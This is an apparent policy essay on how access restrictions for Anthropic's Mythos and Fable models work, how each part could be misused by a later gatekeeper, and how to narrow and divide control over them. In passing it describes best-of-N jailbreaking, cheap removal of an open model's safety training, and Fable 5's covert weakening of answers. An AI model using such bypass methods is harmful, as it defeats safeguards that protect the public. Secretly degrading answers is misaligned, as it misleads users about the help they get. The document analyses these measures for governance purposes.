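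Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, went further than Brooks. In the autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. That was before Black October, the name people gave to a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his view but is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

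The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what attackers could have done in April. By the time of the release, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months, and an attacker with the same skills in April would have found many more unpatched flaws. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret. A disclosure means that somebody found and reported a flaw, as should happen when defence is working, but Lambert also mentions more reports of hacking and strain on the people who respond to attacks. Neither episode shows how many attacks the restriction prevented.

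Restriction and resilience are partly complements, because a head start helps only if people use it to make repairs. The evidence supports giving defenders first use of a model that is substantially better at attacking than earlier ones, but gives much less support to withholding that model after an open one has caught up.

### Where the model could mislead

Nobody knows h. If it were 1%, the ten-year risk would be 11% for the trusted gatekeeper and 37% for the doubtful one, so motive would matter a great deal. If it were 10%, the risks would be 66% and 76%, and motive would hardly matter. There are too few AI developers, with too short a history, to tell which value of h is closer to the truth. The ratio between the two gatekeepers' risks shrinks with time for any h above zero, but we can only guess how fast.

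The yearly risk is probably not constant either. Anthropic's founders hold enough votes to make a hostile takeover unlikely for now, but this protection will weaken as they leave. Officials needed less than three months to gain legal control over who could use a Mythos model. Whether that event counts towards h depends on whether one thinks the officials abused their control. The model therefore still requires judgements about motive, but some of them shift from the present gatekeeper to its possible successors, about whom outsiders know even less.

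P also gives all abuses equal weight, although delaying a competitor's application is much less serious than helping somebody seize a country. Suppose the present gatekeeper would at worst overcharge its customers, while a successor's abuse would be a hundred times as harmful. Successors would then account for about 99% of the first year's expected harm in the trusted gatekeeper's case, and nearly 90% in the doubtful one's. If the worst successors are that bad, even a short restriction needs protection against them, and the present gatekeeper's motive is a minor consideration from the start.

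The assumption that q, h and e are independent is the one most unfair to people who judge by motive, because a sincere gatekeeper may choose safer designs and more careful successors. If it halved h to 1.5% and e to 50%, the chance of abuse within ten years would fall to about 8%, compared with 48% for a doubtful gatekeeper that left both unchanged. People would then still benefit from its good motive long after it had left.

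Sincere people do not always limit their own power, and may see less need to because they trust themselves. Anthropic may be sincere, but it has kept sole discretion to withdraw access. A motive that leads to a safer design is valuable, and outsiders can check the design directly by reading the terms of access and asking who can change them.

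## The parts of an access restriction and how to narrow each one

An access restriction usually has six parts: a list of approved users, checks on identity or nationality, logs of what people ask the model, safety classifiers, the power to cut off access remotely, and custody of the model's weights (its trained parameters). A new gatekeeper could repurpose each part, with more work for some than others. Claude Fable 5 is a good test case because Anthropic described its safeguards publicly, then changed two of them within three months after researchers and customers objected.

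Safety proposals tend to treat these parts as purely beneficial. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends stricter identity checks and fuller records as a model's capability rises. It also recommends keeping the weights of the strongest models private, so that somebody can still monitor, slow, revoke, patch or retire them. These powers make misuse easier to stop, but they pass to whoever runs the developer next, so it makes sense to keep each one as narrow as its purpose allows.

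### The list of approved users

A list of approved organisations limits a dangerous capability to those that have a use for it and can protect their accounts from theft. It is also one of the easiest parts of a restriction to misuse, because whoever controls it needs no engineering work to remove a competitor in minutes or make customers buy other products to stay on it.

A gatekeeper can shorten the list by restricting a dangerous capability instead of a class of people. The classifiers Anthropic launched with Fable 5 in June covered a wide range of security work, so a company that wanted the model's full help checking its own code had to be on the list. Fable 5.1, released in September, still blocks the riskier requests but lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the company no longer needs approval to do that. Attackers can now look for vulnerabilities too, and the most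 skilled of them can write the attack themselves. Anthropic gave up some safety to help a much larger number of defenders.

Where a capability has to stay limited to an approved list, the gatekeeper could approve systems instead of organisations. A hospital would prove that it controls a network, much as a website owner proves control of a site before receiving a security certificate, and the developer would lift the safeguards only for tests on that network. A new gatekeeper could still refuse the hospital, but would find it harder to invent a reason because anyone can check who controls a network.

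This would be less safe than admitting only organisations the developer knows well. A criminal who had already broken into a network might pass the test. The hospital also runs much the same software as thousands of other hospitals, so a dishonest employee who found a flaw there could use it against them.

### Identity and nationality checks

Identity checks stop banned users from opening new accounts. They also discourage misuse, because people know the police could trace them. But a gatekeeper that has stored the documents can search them in minutes to sort its customers by nationality or find out whether a particular journalist is among them. By contrast, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in June 2026, so it could obey an order against foreign nationals only by shutting everyone out.

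A developer often needs to know only whether someone is eligible, and it can learn this without keeping a copy of their passport. Suppose a security researcher shows her passport and proof of her job to an independent verifier. The verifier gives her a digital credential that contains a random number and the words "approved security researcher", signed so that nobody can forge it. The verifier then deletes the documents. The developer checks the signature and lets her in, and blocks her number if she misuses the model. A later owner who wanted to remove all Indian users would find no nationality in the developer's records, although her requests might still reveal hers.

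If banned, the researcher could ask the verifier for a second credential. To prevent this, the verifier could use a secret key to turn her passport number into a code and keep only the code. If she applied again, the new code would match the old one, but nobody without the key could work out her passport number from it.

The police would still find it harder to learn her name after an attack. For the most dangerous tools, that may be too much to give up, and a sealed identity record that only a court can open would be a reasonable compromise. Weaker models need much less than this, and Toh and Jain accept anonymous use of models meant for learning.

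### Usage logs and the 30-day rule

Before June, Anthropic had zero data retention agreements with some business customers, which meant it kept neither their prompts nor the model's answers. It ended this for its strongest models when it launched Fable 5. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), required all traffic on these models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds.

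The rule has a real safety purpose, because some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Any one of them could be an innocent mistake, but hundreds in a row are unlikely to be. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many requests that look harmless individually.

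The same logs would be valuable to a gatekeeper with other aims. A security firm's requests may describe unrepaired holes in its clients' networks, and a rival's requests may reveal its next product. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data or use it for anything except safety. Only a few approved reviewers can read the data, and a record they cannot alter shows each time they do. These rules constrain Anthropic's current staff, but a new owner could rewrite them and search the data within days.

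Deleting data protects customers better than a promise does, because nobody can search deleted data. If Anthropic changed hands, the buyer would inherit about a month of most customers' requests instead of several years' worth. But the buyer could lengthen the storage period on its first day. Short retention therefore protects past requests, but customers also need notice of any change early enough to leave. The drawback for safety is that investigators lose older evidence. If an attacker ran an undetected campaign over three months, only the last third of it would still be in the logs.

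The retention rule was also looser than its name suggests. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company kept data for at least 30 days, and longer for a safety investigation or if the law required it. A court order to preserve all data could therefore suspend deletion. Anthropic could also extend the rule to other models by adding them to a list. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng counted the rule among the sudden changes that unsettled developers.

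Anthropic changed course less than three months later, on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in cloud accounts the customer controls but still lets Anthropic's software check it for misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys and have software do the entire review. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that a month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor safety without retaining customers' data.

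A new owner of Anthropic could change what the software detects, but would no longer have its own archive to search. However, Anthropic relies more on its customers, who can apply their own retention policies, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. A customer that deletes its data quickly may also delete the evidence of a slow attack, and a thief who took over the customer's cloud account might delete that evidence on purpose.

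The change suggests that Anthropic never needed to hold the logs itself, at least for large companies. Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention until the new system was ready. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company had decided it could manage for some months without these customers' logs or accepted more risk to keep their business. Because Anthropic decides who is eligible, the list of exempt customers is another list that a new gatekeeper could use to reward its friends.

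### Safety classifiers

Classifiers let a developer sell a model to the public while withholding the answers it considers dangerous. Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's classifiers. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

The same classifiers also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks. The classifiers intervened in 20.9% of attempts, far above their average across all sessions. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

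A new gatekeeper could train a classifier to recognise a different subject, such as criticism of a government or work on a competing product. This takes some engineering, though Anthropic needed less than three weeks for its new classifier in June. Changing what happens after a classifier recognises a subject should be even quicker.

Notifying users makes this kind of reuse much harder to hide. In Anthropic's own apps, users see when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 has answered instead. Software companies that connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a category attached, and they can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer automatically. But they may not pass the notice on to their users. A doctor who uses a hospital program built on Fable 5 might never learn that a weaker model had answered her question about a virus. Anthropic could fix this by requiring software companies to show the notice to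 their users.

Attackers benefit from notice too, because they learn from each refusal when to try different wording. A developer can limit this benefit by disclosing the subject of the refusal but not the words or patterns that led to it.

### The limits that Fable 5's users could not see

At its launch on 9 June, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that worked without notifying users. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said Anthropic would limit the model's help with developing frontier language models, such as work on training systems or the design of specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could. The card named three possible methods: altering the user's request before the model received it, adjusting the model's internal activity as it worked, and adding a small set of extra trained parameters.

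These hidden limits affected people who used Fable 5 as an assistant while building their own models. The Stimson Center describes the limits as a safeguard against distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers, but distillation attempts triggered a visible switch to Opus 4.8 from the start.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. But they damaged trust far beyond that traffic, because an AI researcher who received any poor answer could not know whether the problem was hard or Anthropic had weakened the model.

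Anthropic apologised on 10 June and revised the system card the next day. Requests that trigger this safeguard now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they do for the other safeguards. But the company kept the limit. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notice but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals.

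Anthropic gave several reasons for the limit. In the system card, it worried about speeding up AI development, and especially about helping developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two more: Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to build competing AI systems with its models, and the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. A heading in the revised card calls the original version "competitive use safeguards".

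Each of these reasons would justify a different restriction. If Anthropic mainly feared careless developers, it could have offered vetted access to careful ones, as it planned to do for biologists and security teams. If it feared foreign chip makers, it had little reason to refuse an American university. And if it feared faster progress by anyone, it should have stopped using the model for its own frontier research, as Jeremy Howard argued at the time. A restriction on everyone except Anthropic fits the commercial reason best.

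Anthropic could reply that it had no quick way to tell careful developers from careless ones, and that the world is safer if a careful company stays ahead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the motive may have been partly competitive and partly about safety, and considers it legitimate either way. These arguments may justify the limit, but they do not explain why Anthropic hid it from the people it affected. Anthropic was already using a visible switch to a weaker model for other subjects, and it adopted the same approach here within two days.

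The episode is weak evidence about Anthropic's motive. A company determined to deceive its users would hardly have described the limits in a public document, even one of 319 pages. Its quick apology also proves little about its sincerity, because Anthropic gave up only the secrecy and kept the restriction.

It is better evidence of how easily a developer can extend a safety mechanism. Outside testers had confirmed that Mythos-class models were dangerous in cybersecurity. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was in AI development, yet it applied a more intrusive limit there. The hidden methods would work equally well on other subjects, and a later owner could use them to give a competitor's programmers slightly worse code.

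Goldman traces the protests to the paragraph in the system card and does not mention anyone noticing weakened answers before that. A later owner could leave that paragraph out, so users need more than a promise of notice. Independent testers could send the same requests through ordinary accounts and through an unrestricted version of the model, then look for differences that no notice explains. Giving them access to the unrestricted version would create a small additional risk of theft or misuse.

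### Remote revocation

Remote revocation lets a developer stop an attack in progress, lock a stolen account or withdraw a model whose safeguards have failed. A new gatekeeper could use it to cut off a critic or a whole country within minutes, with no technical changes. The gatekeeper could also slow a customer's service, which the customer might mistake for a fault.

The refusal categories on Fable 5 suggest a way to narrow this power. When a developer removes a customer, it could state which rule the customer broke, what kind of evidence it has and what the customer must do to return. The developer could still invent a reason, but the customer could dispute it, and several customers could compare the reasons they were given. The same duty should apply to deliberate slowing. A criminal may learn from the explanation what gave him away, so the developer may need to withhold details of how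 it detected him.

A developer can also take away less. If someone seems to have stolen a hospital's account, the developer could switch the account from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while it investigates. The hospital's software would keep running, and the thief would lose access to the strongest model. The switch could end automatically after 14 days unless the developer produced evidence for continuing it. This is less safe than closing the account, because a thief can do some harm with the weaker model and might wait for the 14 days to pass.

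### Custody of the weights

Every other part of an access restriction depends on who holds the weights, since a person with a copy can run the model without an access list, logs or classifiers. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model, for less than $200 in computing.

A new owner would not even need to do that. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, the owner could run the unrestricted version for its own purposes almost immediately, and nobody outside the company would have to know. Outsiders would find this much harder, but perhaps not impossible. Anthropic conceded in June that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

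Gomes discusses a technical measure that could narrow custody. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. A developer could encrypt the weights so that they open only inside such an area, and only if the approved classifiers and logging software are also running. An employee who copied the encrypted file could not use it.

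This protects the weights from employees better than from owners, because whoever can approve new software can approve a version without classifiers. Requiring approval from several parties would reduce that risk. The arrangement would also slow urgent repairs, and safety researchers would need special permission to examine a model's internal workings. The same hardware could limit where a model runs, so a government that controlled the approvals would have a new way to exclude foreigners.

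A developer could also publish the weights of an old model once an open-weight model of equal skill exists. Users would then no longer depend on the developer for that capability. But publication is irreversible, so the developer would first need to test for more than the skill that led to the restriction.

### Making the restriction expire

A gatekeeper can limit all six parts at once by setting the restriction to expire on a fixed date unless the gatekeeper presents fresh evidence of danger. The evidence might include a new outside test comparing the restricted model with the best open-weight one, and a count of harmless requests the classifiers have blocked.

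If Anthropic had announced a six-month limit when it withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April, the restriction would have come up for renewal on 7 October. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic would have struggled to justify another six months for Mythos Preview on those grounds, but it could have restricted a newer, more capable model based on new tests. The restriction on help with AI development might have been even harder to renew, because Anthropic was so uncertain about the risk in June.

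A restriction could lapse while testers are still arguing about the results. A developer that only sells access can reimpose it, so an early lapse is less serious than publishing weights too early, but attackers could use the model in the meantime. A single extension of perhaps 30 days for unfinished tests would reduce that risk. Renewal could also become a formality if the gatekeeper judged its own evidence.

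The restriction should expire, but a customer's approval usually should not. If a security firm had to reapply every six months, the gatekeeper would have regular chances to refuse it, and the firm would have more reason not to criticize the gatekeeper. Approval could instead continue until the gatekeeper had evidence against the firm. The drawback is that a firm whose security had become careless might keep its access longer than it should.

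### Reuses and narrowing measures

| Part | Possible reuse | Narrowing measure | Safety given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of approved users | Excluding competitors or rewarding allies | Restrict specific capabilities, and approve systems instead of organisations | Attackers can use whatever leaves the list |
| Identity and nationality checks | Removing one country's citizens or finding critics | A signed credential that shows only eligibility | Misuse is harder to trace to a person |
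| Usage logs | Searching for trade secrets and unrepaired flaws | Short retention, or storage controlled by the customer | Slow attacks leave less evidence |
| Safety classifiers | Blocking other subjects or secretly weakening answers | Notice of every limit, checked by outside testers | Attackers learn when to rephrase |
| Remote revocation | Punishing a critic or cutting off a country | Stated reasons, and temporary downgrades that end automatically | Attackers may learn how they were caught or wait for access to return |
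| Custody of the weights | Running the model secretly without safeguards | Encrypted weights that open only with approved software | Urgent repairs and safety research take longer |
| The whole restriction | Keeping customers dependent after the danger has passed | Expiry unless renewed on fresh evidence | Access may widen before the tests are finished |

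## Dividing control over an access restriction

A company that limits its own power over who can use an AI system can usually remove those limits later, and so can its next owner. The limits last only if somebody outside the company has to agree before they change.

### Approval by several parties

One way to divide control is to require at least k of n separate parties to approve any change. For example, five parties could each hold a signing key, and the system that manages the list of approved users would accept a change only with three valid signatures. The key holders might be the developer, a hospital association, a university, a security institute and a charity.

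The same rule can protect a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola and so reveal the key. Infinitely many parabolas pass through two points, so two dishonest holders who pool their points learn nothing useful.

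Let p be the chance that somebody has bribed, hacked or otherwise compromised a given holder. If the holders are independent, the chance that exactly i of them are compromised is

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i holders out of n. Misuse is possible if i is at least k. With five holders, three needed and p at 10%, the chance is 0.81% for exactly three, 0.045% for four and 0.001% for five, or about 0.9% in total. A single gatekeeper with the same weakness would be compromised 10% of the time. All the percentages here are invented.

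If there is also a 5% chance that one authority can compel all five holders at once, the chance of misuse rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%. Recruiting more holders barely helps, because the authority can compel nine people as easily as five. With nine holders and five needed, the chance of misuse is still 5.1%. If the authority can reach only two of the original five, it needs a third holder who is already compromised, and the total falls to about 2.2%. The holders' independence therefore matters more than their number, and five directors of one company, or five American charities, are less independent than they seem.

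Requiring three signatures works best against an insider, who cannot collect them alone. It works against a new owner only if the owner cannot appoint, pay or dismiss the other holders. It is weakest against a government, which may not need the holders. For example, requiring more signatures could not have made Anthropic keep its computers running in defiance of the Commerce Department's order of 12 June.

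OpenAI described a small version of shared approval in 2023. Its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft had to give approval before either company could deploy a model above a certain capability, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and stood to profit from each release. Deciding whether to deploy a model is also different from deciding which customers may use it.

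### Vetoes and sale clauses

A developer could also make the decisions itself but give one outside body a veto over a few, such as removing a long-standing user or training a safety classifier on a new subject. If each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that both are is 1%, which is nearly as good as requiring three of five parties to agree. But an outside body that is absent or obstinate one time in ten would block a tenth of the sound changes that need its approval.

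A veto also works only on decisions, so the outside body couldn't use it if a gatekeeper left a hospital's application unanswered for a year. The body would need the power to decide overdue applications itself, and the expertise to do so safely.

A sale of the company calls for a different protection. The developer could add a change-of-control clause to its agreements with approved users. Such clauses are common in commercial contracts and give one side new rights if somebody takes over the other. Under a milder version, the new owner could not remove existing users, change their terms of access or alter the rules on logs until an outside body had reviewed its plans. Under a stronger version, the restriction itself would lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the new owner justified it with fresh evidence of danger. Lifting the safeguards on the day of the sale would be a mistake, because attackers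 would get in before anyone had checked whether the danger remained.

The stronger clause would make the company less attractive to a buyer who wanted exclusive control, since the sale would put that control in doubt. But a sale is hard to define. Investors trade Anthropic's shares every day without changing who runs the company, and the departure of a few founders could change that with no sale. A better trigger would be a change in who can elect most of the directors, or a government's acquisition of a veto. Even that would miss deals like Microsoft's in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The clause would also have to cover exclusive licences and transfers of model weights.

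Approved users should be able to enforce the clause in court, because the company is unlikely to enforce it against its own new owner. The clause offers no protection against an insider, and an export-control order would trigger it only if it named such orders. Even then, a private contract could not authorise the developer to disobey the law.

### Equal treatment and a right to reasons

In 1887 the US Congress banned railways from giving any customer an undue preference, because a railway could ruin a merchant by charging his rival less. A similar duty would require a gatekeeper to admit everyone who meets its published safety conditions, or to put them in the same queue if computing power is short. The duty should also cover price, speed and safeguards, since a gatekeeper could otherwise admit a competitor and then serve it badly.

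A new owner could define a qualified user as one with a certificate that only its business partners hold. An outside body should therefore approve the conditions for access and compare similar applications. If a gatekeeper admitted 80 of 100 security firms that used its parent company's cloud but only 50 of 100 equally secure firms that did not, it would have to explain the difference.

This duty would restrain an owner well but would do little to restrain an insider. It could also help a developer resist informal pressure from a government. When the White House reportedly objected to 70 more companies joining Project Glasswing, Anthropic had no legal duty to those companies that it could cite. A formal order would still override the duty unless the law prevented it.

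Applicants can use such a right only if they know why the gatekeeper refused them. A statute could require gatekeepers to give notice before removing a user, give written reasons for every refusal, and allow an appeal to somebody they do not control. The EU adopted similar rules for online marketplaces in 2019. A marketplace normally had to give a trader reasons and 30 days' notice before expelling it, and most marketplaces had to run a complaints system. The rules do not protect customers of a developer that sells its own model directly, because such a developer is not a marketplace.

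American agencies already have a comparable duty when they withdraw a licence. They must usually first give written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the conduct was wilful or public safety requires faster action. But Congress exempted export controls from these rules and from the usual court review of agency decisions. In June, Lutnick therefore used one of the agency powers with the fewest procedural limits.

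A statute is the strongest protection against a new owner, because the owner cannot repeal it. Its protection against officials is limited by its exemptions. It would do little to stop an insider, though a duty to record reasons would make an unexplained change to the list easier to notice.

### Published powers and a classified threshold

The EU's AI Act and the American executive order of June 2026 both let a government examine a developer's model. Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, require access to the model and appoint independent experts for the evaluation. In both cases the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Under the American order, participation is officially voluntary, but a classified threshold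 determines which models qualify.

RUSI regards this contrast as the central issue. It accepts that governments may need access to models, but objects that no outsider can see the American criteria. It also asks whether 30 days of early access is the minimum a cyber review needs or only the period that could be negotiated. A developer can compare a demand under Article 92 with the text of the law and challenge it in court, but a developer that the NSA places above a classified threshold cannot easily argue that the threshold is wrong.

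Secrecy has a purpose, because a public threshold would reveal to foreign intelligence services which skills worry the United States most, and a developer might train its model to score just below it. But a government can keep its test questions secret while publishing the kinds of ability it tests, the process and the right to object, much as an examination board publishes a syllabus.

The European rules have gaps too. RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. More importantly, Articles 91 and 92 cover the regulator's access to a model, not the customer's. If Anthropic refused a hospital in Lyon, neither article would entitle the hospital to reasons or an appeal. The articles are a good example of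 how to limit a government's power, but someone would still have to write equivalent rules for a gatekeeper such as Anthropic.

Common rules would also make it harder to pressure developers one at a time. RUSI argues that without them, each company negotiates alone, and a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse a request.

### Suppliers under different governments

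Customers can protect themselves by having another developer to switch to. If both developers are American, this protects customers against a new owner or a rogue employee at one company, but much less against the US government. On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both offering their newest models only to limited groups of customers because of the same administration.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that buying the same model through a different cloud doesn't protect access to it. Businesses that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. They compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars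 on their own systems, although Europe had been an American ally for decades.

Few countries could do the same with frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A third independent supplier is therefore years away at best.

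A country could more realistically protect itself by keeping copies of good open-weight models and computers to run them on, which Woodward and Rogoyski expect to cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody can switch these models off remotely, and even an older one can do much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and deciding which flaws to repair first. But the country has to replace its models as attackers improve, and the countries that produced them may not release new ones. China could withhold future models, and in July there were reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise keeping lawfully obtained weights instead of relying on a website to keep offering them.

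A supplier can also promise to resist an order to restrict access. RUSI cites Microsoft's pledge to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. The pledge would offer some protection against an order of doubtful legality, but not in the first hours after the order was issued.

### What the evaluators and the accord cover

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic would take the first step on its own, by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

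Anthropic has taken some steps towards this. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly. The terms were still changing that month. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed sources saying that both developers had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions.

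Anthropic holds in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. Its first choice, the consultancy Accenture, raises a related problem because Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article adds that other evaluators have argued against such ties in an open letter.

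OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the team's members and chooses which staff they may interview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

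None of this work is about who gets access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the subjects: whether models covertly work against their developers, what happens inside them during training, and how well OpenAI tests and monitors them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also focuses on models that might subvert their developers. METR is not allowed to see customer data at Anthropic, which would make it hard to check whether the company treats similar customers alike.

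The evaluators could still help indirectly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it found the danger smaller than Anthropic believed, biologists would have better grounds to ask for access. Evaluators who study training might also catch an insider tampering with a model. If their task were modestly extended, evaluators could inspect a sample of refused applications, with names removed, and publish how often the stated reason was valid.

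The White House accord also does not address access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control over what models do: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise it.

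CNA reports that by the end of the year, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team and announce a process to prevent models from entering other computer systems unexpectedly. The board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027. A company could do all this on time and still remove a critic from its access list without explanation. The committees would also be a poor check on a new owner, who would normally gain the power to choose the directors.

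### Correcting mistakes and acting in an emergency

Every protection against misuse also hinders legitimate change. When Anthropic's customers objected to the hidden limits on Fable 5, the company was able to make them visible within two days because nobody else had to agree. If the change had needed approval from a panel that met once a month, the limits might have stayed hidden for weeks. A wrong rule can also become permanent. If a statute had fixed the classifiers' subjects in 2024, it might have focused on false news stories and barely covered hacking.

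To see the trade-off, suppose, as before, that each of five holders has a 10% chance of being compromised and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable or unreasonable when a sound change is needed.

| Approvals needed | Compromised holders could force a change | Absent or unreasonable holders could block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
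| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A wrong change and a blocked change are rarely equally harmful, so loosening a restriction can require a different number of approvals from tightening it. Requiring three of five approvals is a sensible compromise when the two harms are equal.

Suppose one holder can loosen the restriction, but tightening it takes four. This rule protects honest users from exclusion and keeps old restrictions from piling up. However, there is a 41% chance that some holder is willing to let criminals in, and an 8% chance that the group could not respond to an emergency. If the restriction were reimposed later, the criminals would still know about the software flaws they had already found.

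With the thresholds reversed, any one holder could stop an attack at once. But the 41% figure would then apply to wrongful exclusion, which would take four holders to undo. Harm from exclusion is also easier to overlook than a bank robbery, because a hospital that could not test its records system may never learn what it missed.

It makes sense for a restriction to be hard to loosen while attackers have no equivalent of the model, but once they do, a restriction that is easy to loosen is the safer default. Publishing a model's weights should always require several approvals, because nobody can reverse it.

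Emergencies need an exception in either case. Suppose a real attack would do 20 units of harm a day, suspending a capability for everyone would do users 1 unit of harm a day, and the holders need three days to meet. Suspending at once does 3 units of harm over those three days, while waiting does 60 if the alarm is real, so suspension is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being true. But if nobody investigated, the same calculation would justify extending the suspension day after day for a year. One holder should therefore be able to suspend a capability for a few days, after which the suspension ends unless three holders have seen evidence and agreed to extend it. The same holder should not be able to start another suspension on the same grounds.

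Suspending everyone's access in an emergency hurts the gatekeeper's friends and revenue as well as its critics, so the gatekeeper is unlikely to do it lightly. A power to suspend named customers is much more tempting to abuse and should require evidence about the particular account. A government's emergency power could work the same way, with a short suspension first, then reasons and a hearing within days.

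Most corrections don't need to be so difficult. The outside holders could control only the purpose of the restriction and the rules for changing it, and let engineers adjust the classifiers within that purpose. A change that only gives users more information, such as Anthropic's change in June, should need no approval. A change to the purpose could take effect after a delay of perhaps 60 days. A new owner that won over three of the five holders could still redirect the restriction, but its customers would have two months to object in court or move to another supplier.
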